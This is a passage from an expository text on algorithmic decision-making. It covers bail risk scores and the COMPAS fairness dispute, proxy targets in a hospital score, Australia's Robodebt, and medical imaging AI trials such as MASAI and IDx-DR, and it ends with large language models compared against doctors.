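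The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the score in every case. In practice, judges sometimes override scores, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops ways to measure how overrides affect accuracy.

The explanation for the judges' mistakes resembles Goldberg's result with clinical psychologists. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges achieved. The judges had seen the defendants in person, but whatever they took from demeanour or clothes made their decisions worse on average.

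An ordinary regression, which weights each fact separately, would have achieved about four-fifths of the gain that modern machine learning did.

Bail decisions are also unusually well suited to risk scores, because the law makes them depend on a prediction. When sentencing, a judge has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of another crime. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude that a program could improve sentencing just because it predicted reoffending better.

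In the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, Black and Hispanic people and members of other minorities made up 89% of those jailed by the judges and 90% of those the score would have jailed, though the score had no information about race. The study also found that a modified ranking could reduce missed court dates, detention and racial disparity at the same time. But discrimination is hard to measure because researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate it. They found that a learned score would recommend release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave if released.

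### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

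| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but COMPAS flagged them | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but COMPAS did not flag them | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because of the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe defended the score using the third row. About six in ten people with a higher-risk score in each group went on to reoffend, so a judge can read that score in much the same way for either race.

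ProPublica replied that this standard serves the judges who buy and use the product, while the score does the most harm to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals. Both sides had their figures right, but they disagreed about which figures should be equal.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no score could have satisfied both sides. Four quantities describe how a flag performs in a group of people:

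- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score doesn't flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

The last two are the complements of sensitivity and specificity. The four are tied together by simple counting:

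FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged, so that 60% of flags are right | 200 | 120 |
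| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, the score's flags are equally likely to be correct and reoffenders are equally likely to be missed, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there. Since the same share of flags is wrong in each group, group A also has more false flags, and they fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

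A court could insist on equal false-positive rates instead. If the score flagged 280 harmless people in group B, the rate there would also be 40%. But only 180 of the 460 flags in group B would then be right, so a flag would mean a 39% risk in group B and a 60% risk in group A. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Moving the cutoff doesn't help either. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at cutoffs of both 4 and 7.

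The equation holds for any yes-or-no judgement, including a judge's. A judge who was equally reliable about both groups would produce the same imbalance, so unequal false-positive rates alone are no reason to prefer judges to COMPAS. The rates still matter when deciding what to do with a flag. Chouldechova's analysis concerns flags that lead to a harsher penalty. When a flag leads to help, such as a place in a drug treatment programme, people wrongly left unflagged have more reason to complain than those wrongly flagged.

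The proof takes the base rates as given, but the Broward County rates count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this error lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding holds.

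### Untrained people against COMPAS

The COMPAS score that ProPublica's critics and defenders were arguing about wasn't very accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, with their sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137 features.

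The company, by then renamed equivant, objected to that number. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items measure defendants' needs and aren't used in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make COMPAS more accurate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) raised a stronger challenge in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, pointing out that the experiment had made the task easy for people. It gave participants only a few facts, nearly all useful, and told them after each answer whether they were right. About half of the defendants had reoffended, so not knowing the base rate would do little harm to a person's predictions. Judges, however, work with long case files, seldom learn the outcome, and often have to predict rare events.

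Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. With the original set-up they got the original result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But when the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants committed, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback. Without it they were right only 60% of the time, because they greatly overestimated the risk even though the instructions gave the base rate.

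Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have matched COMPAS's 89% accuracy, so rankings give a better comparison. In one group, 9% of former offenders returned to prison, and participants saw ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drinking. The half whom participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected from random selection. The figure was 74% for an established risk score and 80% for a regression that Lin and colleagues fitted. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but improved the participants' rankings only slightly.

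The replication supports the familiar result that formulas weigh many pieces of weak evidence better than people do. But neither experiment tested judges or showed that COMPAS is worth paying for when a formula using two facts is almost as accurate.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A score can predict its target accurately and still be a poor measure of what its users care about. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The score was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had fitted it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because insurance records contain costs but not need.

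Healthcare costs and health needs differ because American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in this study. People with poor access to doctors have smaller medical bills. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for white patients.

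The score predicted costs about equally well for both races, so checking it against that target would not have exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had medical records that let them compare the score with the patients' health. They then fitted new scores to the same data. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

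*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues) uses the case to illustrate a general difference between people and learned models. A nurse has a rough idea of what "need" means, while a model has only the column of numbers that somebody picked to represent it. The nurse may still judge need badly. But replacing the column was much easier than retraining thousands of nurses would be, and the improvement was easy to measure.

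### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to work out on paper, not a learned model. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had people's annual earnings, so the program spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person couldn't prove that the reported earnings were correct, the government demanded money back.

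Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights without work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, that produces a debt of A$6,500 that the person doesn't owe. The rule gave the right answer only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

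Government staff had previously used such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and often asked employers for the details. The new scheme dropped most of this work and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

People could appeal, but their appeals didn't correct the rule. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare cases ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who won, but never took the question to a higher court. Because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, other recipients couldn't learn of them, and the government kept demanding payment. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method didn't comply with the law.

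The government conceded the point in court in November 2019. By then it had demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from families who linked it to suicides. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt was as consistent as the formulas that outperformed clinicians, but consistency helps only if the rule is roughly valid. Nobody had tested Robodebt's rule against cases where the true fortnightly earnings were known, although the government had many from earlier investigations.

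### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think these failures have common causes that better engineering can't remove. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. This description covers COMPAS and the hospital score, but not Robodebt, because people wrote its rule by hand.

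Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws, four of which have appeared in the cases above. Developers predict something other than what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. Errors affect some groups more than others. People can't effectively challenge a decision, and giving them the means to do so would eliminate much of the promised saving.

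Knowing someone's risk isn't enough to know whether an intervention would help them, as in the radiotherapy example. Scores can also be wrong when the people being scored differ from those in the original data, a problem called distribution shift. One bail score drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 places, but some courts that use it see less than a tenth as much violent reoffending as there was in its data, so it greatly overestimates the danger their defendants pose. People also change their behaviour to improve their scores. Borrowers open store credit cards they don't need because it raises their credit rating, though having the cards doesn't make them more likely to repay a loan.

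Wang and colleagues then examined eight systems in use, including COMPAS and scores for job applicants and life insurance, and found some evidence of all seven flaws in each. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They say outsiders now have to prove harm one system at a time.

The evidence is uneven. For the life insurance score, all seven findings rest on partial or indirect evidence. More importantly, finding a flaw in a score doesn't show how much harm the flaw does, or whether the people who would otherwise decide would do less harm. Like risk scores, New York's judges had to predict missed court dates without ever learning what jailed defendants would have done. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*,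 give this more weight, and argue that many bad algorithms in criminal justice are bad because people built them carelessly.

Careful development doesn't always prevent bias. Amsterdam spent several years building a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for investigation. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the training data until the difference had nearly gone, but when the city tried the model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead. Because of the trial, the city learned of the problem before the model was in general use, and it abandoned the project.

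That favours one part of the critics' case, that developers should have to produce evidence before a system affects people who can't avoid it. The evidence should include a comparison with whatever the system would replace. The bail study comes close to this standard on accuracy, but COMPAS was used for years without meeting it. Wang and colleagues' suggested replacements for learned scores include simple formulas, published eligibility rules and, for scarce things such as university places, a lottery among everyone who qualifies. These alternatives would need the same test.

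Their objection about interventions is harder to answer with a better score. The bail study examines whom to jail so that fewer people miss court, and assumes that jail is the remedy. In another New York study, published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah sent text-message reminders to people with court dates for minor offences, which reduced missed appearances by about a fifth. The defendants in the bail study faced more serious charges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a reminder costs almost nothing and doesn't require jailing anyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose many contributors include all four of the critics, accordingly urges researchers to evaluate a score as a change of policy, by what happens to people after officials start using it.

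## Learned models in hospitals, 2016 to 2026

Researchers who test a medical program have an advantage over those who study bail scores, because a biopsy or a year or two of follow-up usually shows whether a patient had the disease. Hospitals also had many scans that doctors had already labelled. Neural networks became good at sorting everyday photographs around 2012, and medical images were an obvious next use.

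### How a network learns to read a scan

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The usual network for images passes small filters over this grid. A filter might cover nine points at a time, multiply each one's brightness by a separate weight and add up the results. A high total means that the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between light and dark. A second layer of filters works on the first layer's totals and can pick out combinations of edges, and later layers pick out larger shapes. The last layer produces a probability that the scan shows disease.

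Nobody chooses the weights. The network produces a probability for a labelled scan, and the training program calculates a penalty, L, usually with the same kind of formula as for the bail score. It then works out how the penalty would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the penalty:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many thousands of scans.

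The procedure strengthens the weights for anything in the picture that helps to predict the label, whether or not it has to do with the disease. Patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray department often have their picture taken in bed with a portable machine, and those pictures look different. Technicians also place a small metal marker on the film to show left and right, and hospitals use different markers. A network can learn that one style of marker goes with pneumonia because the hospital that uses it has more pneumonia patients. With Goldberg's rule, anyone could see which five scores it used. A network has millions of weights, so a shortcut of this kind is hard to find by inspection. (Philosophers disagree about whether that opacity matters in itself.)

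### Reader studies, 2016 to 2020

The first well-known results came from reader studies, in which a program and doctors judge the same stored images. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on 128,175 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. They tested it on two new sets of photographs and treated the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. On the larger set, of 9,963 images, the network had 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity at one cutoff, and 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity at another.

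Similar results followed for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a program that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists on nine collections of scans. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google compared a network with radiologists' original decisions about 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women. The network's false-negative rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of the first radiologist to read each British scan, and 9.4 points lower than that of the American radiologists. It also raised fewer false alarms in both countries.

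These studies somewhat overstated how well the programs compared with radiologists. A radiologist in a reader study knows that no patient depends on the answer, sees far more cancers than in a normal week, and may not have the patient's earlier scans. Researchers often summarise accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a program or radiologist scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. According to *ESR Essentials*, a systematic review found an average AUC of 0.87 for programs and 0.81 for radiologists in mammogram reader studies. When researchers instead used the decisions radiologists had made during real screening, programs and radiologists did about equally well.

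### X-rays from other hospitals

A Stanford team reported in 2017 that its network, CheXNet, was better than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training images and the 420 test images came from the same collection, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had published.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well neural networks trained on X-rays from some hospitals work on X-rays from others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, a neural network did significantly worse on X-rays from another hospital than on new X-rays from where it was trained.

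The network that did best on new patients from its own training hospitals had trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.93 on those patients but 0.82 on patients in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's, so a rule that ignored the lungs and called every Mount Sinai patient high-risk would have had an AUC of 0.86. The networks could have used this shortcut, because when Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

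They then varied the shortcut deliberately. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-back cases from those hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on the held-back cases rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. A good result on held-back cases from the same hospitals can therefore come from a shortcut, and adding a second hospital to the training data doesn't necessarily help. The remedy is external validation, a test on patients from a place that supplied none of the training data.

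The Leeds abdominal-pain program had this problem decades earlier. The problem can also occur within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a network for spotting COVID-19 in chest X-rays at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the collection used to build it and 0.67 on a second collection, which ran nearly a year further into the pandemic.

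### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist, whose reply could take ten weeks. A program that gave a result within minutes would be useful.

Before Google's system went into clinics, its developers tested it on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reported a sensitivity of 97% for the system and 74% for the programme's human graders, with specificities of 96% and 98%.

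For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room they could darken, and nurses were working through long queues. Sometimes a nurse could see that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, but the rules still required a referral, which could mean a day of travel and a day's lost pay for the patient. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Uploads were slow, and at one clinic the internet failed for two hours.

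The network may still have judged the pictures it accepted correctly. But if it rejects a fifth of pictures and has a sensitivity of 97% on the rest, it correctly flags only about 77% of diseased eyes, assuming disease is equally common in both groups. Finding disease in the rejected group depends on whether the patient makes the trip. Refusing to judge a blurred picture is a sensible precaution, as MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was, but somebody has to follow up the rejected pictures, and the clinics had little capacity to do it.

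The network itself performed well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients in the national programme. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the pictures, and their specificities were almost identical.

### The Epic sepsis model

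Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Each hour's delay in treating it raises the death rate by about 4%, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, built a score that monitors a patient's record and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely. The score's first version was a weighted sum, with the same weights in every hospital. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the score.

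Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis score. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the score on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the score missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

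*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Timing explains part of this spread. When a second Michigan team, in 2024, counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The score had apparently been tracking signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests and drugs they ordered. This shortcut, similar to the one involving the portable X-ray machine, makes the score look accurate in old records but gives the doctor very little warning.

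Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four American health systems and found much better AUCs, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. Most alerts were still false, as one would expect when few patients have the disease, and performance varied a lot between institutions. Local training reduces the mismatch between the patients a model was trained on and those it is used on, but it also gives every hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next. The study advises each hospital to run its own test.

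### The MASAI trial

All of these studies compare judgements. To find out whether patients are better off, researchers can randomly choose which patients' doctors use the program, and then follow everyone. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this with 105,934 women at four sites in the Swedish screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers later excluded 19 of the women.

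*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two procedures. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to look at the image before switching the marks on. In both groups, they could send a hard case to a meeting of two colleagues.

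In MASAI, radiologists looked at every mammogram and made every decision to call a woman back, so the trial tested AI-supported reading rather than AI alone.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

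| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Because fewer cancers were missed and false alarms barely increased, a hospital, unlike the invented clinic, doesn't have to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth.

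The results for interval cancers are less conclusive. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the group screened with AI support and 93 in the group screened without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that aim, but it didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

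Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the other 65 would probably have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. Early detection may save lives if the cancer would have surfaced later, but if it never would have, the woman is treated unnecessarily and the measured sensitivity still rises. Encouragingly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers would eventually have surfaced.

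The results depended heavily on the radiologists' judgement. The program gave 7.2% of mammograms a score of 10, and the radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women. If every score of 10 had led to an automatic recall, about 3,800 women would have been recalled instead of 1,110. Radiologists were supposed to recall women whose mammograms were in the 1.2% that the program rated most suspicious, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of this group.

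The radiologists may also have learned to use the program better. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 80,033 women and reported a 20% gain in cancers found, which chance could just about explain. All the results come from one program, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience. A larger trial may show how far these results apply elsewhere. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it began in November at 30 sites.

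### Scans that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic system in any field of medicine that needs no specialist to interpret the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether there is more than mild diabetic retinopathy. If there is, the patient goes to a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer accepts liability for the program's result by contract, which is exceptional.

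The evidence came from a demanding trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, of 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. It took place in primary care clinics like those where doctors would use the system. The company had to set its targets beforehand, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Clinic staff took the pictures after standard training, and specialists at a separate centre made the true diagnosis using wider photographs and a second type of scan that the program didn't have. The program reached a sensitivity of 87.2%, though the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 82%, and a specificity of 90.7%. It could judge 96.1% of patients, far more than in the Thai clinics.

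At these rates, in a population where 24% had the disease, the program would find about 208 of the 238 affected people in every 1,000, miss 30 and send 71 people without the disease to a specialist. The trial didn't compare it with doctors. But for people who would otherwise have had no eye examination, the relevant alternative is no screening, which would find none of the 238. The makers of later eye-screening systems have produced the same kind of evidence. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of them employees of the company concerned, report three such studies with more than 1,200 patients.

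Breast screening, where the alternative is two radiologists, took longer to reach this point. Most proposals let the program clear only the mammograms it scores as lowest risk. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, found designs that cleared between 20% and 70% of all mammograms.

A Spanish trial published in March 2026 tested the idea on 31,301 women. The program classed low-risk mammograms as normal on its own, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Every woman also had the standard double reading, so nobody depended on the program alone. Radiologists' workload fell by 64%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 7.3 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*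 reports that recalls also rose by nearly 15%. Unlike in MASAI, then, somebody has to weigh the extra cancers detected against the extra false alarms. The higher detection rate also isn't evidence that the program is better than radiologists at clearing low-risk mammograms, because radiologists had its help with the mammograms they did read.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal. A program that cleared every mammogram would therefore be about 97% accurate, so high overall accuracy means little here, as with violent crime in the COMPAS data. The program should be judged by how many cancers are among the mammograms it clears, and how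 many of those cancers two radiologists would have found.

Vara's software had already been tested in a large study of routine German screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which found more cancers with AI than without. The study is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. They also still read the scans, so the study didn't test whether the software could clear scans alone. The certification does address distribution shift. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, a monitoring system sets the cutoff separately for each site and tracks changes in the X-ray equipment and in daily performance. English researchers have proposed a simpler check for eye screening, described in Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for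 Diabetic Retinopathy*. People would review every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones, which would reveal missed disease that nobody had a reason to look for.

Other programs are moving from one disease to many. In June 2026 American regulators gave a program that drafts chest X-ray reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but isn't an approval. The program covers more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). A trial like the one for IDx-DR would need enough patients with each finding, and some findings are rare.

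A program can also look for women at high risk of cancer among those whose mammograms radiologists have judged normal, a task radiologists don't normally attempt. The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used an AI score to do this. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the researchers invited the women with the top 6.9% of scores and gave an MRI scan to a random half of those who agreed. MRI is more sensitive than a mammogram but too expensive to offer everyone. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, December 2026) reported that failures of early detection were less than a fifth as common among women who had the MRI. Both groups had high scores, so the trial measured how much the extra scan helps the women the program selects.

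## General-purpose models against professionals, 1987 to 2026

A network that reads mammograms can't advise a client about a contract or forecast an election. The founders of AI wanted one program that could do all of these things. The General Problem Solver didn't achieve this, but researchers returned to the aim in the 1980s.

### How general-purpose agents returned

In 1987 John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described Soar, a program that treated every task as a search for steps leading from the present state to a goal. If-then rules proposed the next step. When they proposed no step, or several with no reason to prefer one, Soar set a new goal of working out what to do next. It saved the solution as a new rule so it wouldn't get stuck in the same place again. Soar solved puzzles and did part of XCON's job of configuring computers, but people still had to write the rules it started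 with.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defined the field as the design of rational agents. An agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent uses what it has perceived so far to pick the action with the best expected result, according to a measure its designer chooses. It faces the same problem as the bank deciding whether to approve a payment, but at every step. The definition applies to any subject but doesn't specify where the agent gets its knowledge.

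One possible source was trial and error. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score alone. It began by pressing buttons at random and learned to estimate how many points would follow from each move. In 29 of the games it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. But it had to learn each game from scratch, and it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Many consequential decisions, such as a judge's decision to jail a defendant, also provide no score to learn from.

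The other source was text. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. Its penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word. Learning some medicine helps a network predict the next word of a medical textbook, so the model picks up knowledge that nobody wrote out for it as rules. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, without being trained specifically for those tasks.

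Developers then refined these models with rewards. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and developers adjusted the model to score well with that network. OpenAI also rewarded o1, released in 2024, for solving problems with checkable answers, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning before replying. Finally, developers gave models tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs. A model that chooses which tools to use and which steps to take towards a goal is an agent in the textbook's sense.

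### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1 and its preview version with hundreds of doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. The researchers randomly chose emergency patients whom the hospital had admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. They copied each record as it stood at three points: after a nurse's first assessment, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission. The model and two qualified internists received only this text and listed up to five possible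 diagnoses.

Two other internists read the whole record, including later visits, to settle the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A program had put every list into the same style. One grader said they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had written 84% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the true diagnosis or one very close to it.

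| Record available | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the nurse's assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At the first stage the model succeeded with 51 patients and the better internist with 42. By admission the gap was only two patients, which chance could easily explain. The internists were also making assessments that emergency doctors usually make. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency staff mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, so diagnosis is only part of the job. The hospital had admitted all these patients, so the test doesn't show how the model would judge the many people an emergency department can safely send home.

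Another of the experiments bears more directly on harm. In 18 teaching cases, the researchers counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model listed, meaning illnesses that are dangerous to overlook. It typically listed 92% of them, which wasn't significantly more than the doctors did. In the same set of cases, the model was much better at setting out its reasoning, getting full marks 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for senior doctors.

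### MAI-DxO and the journal cases

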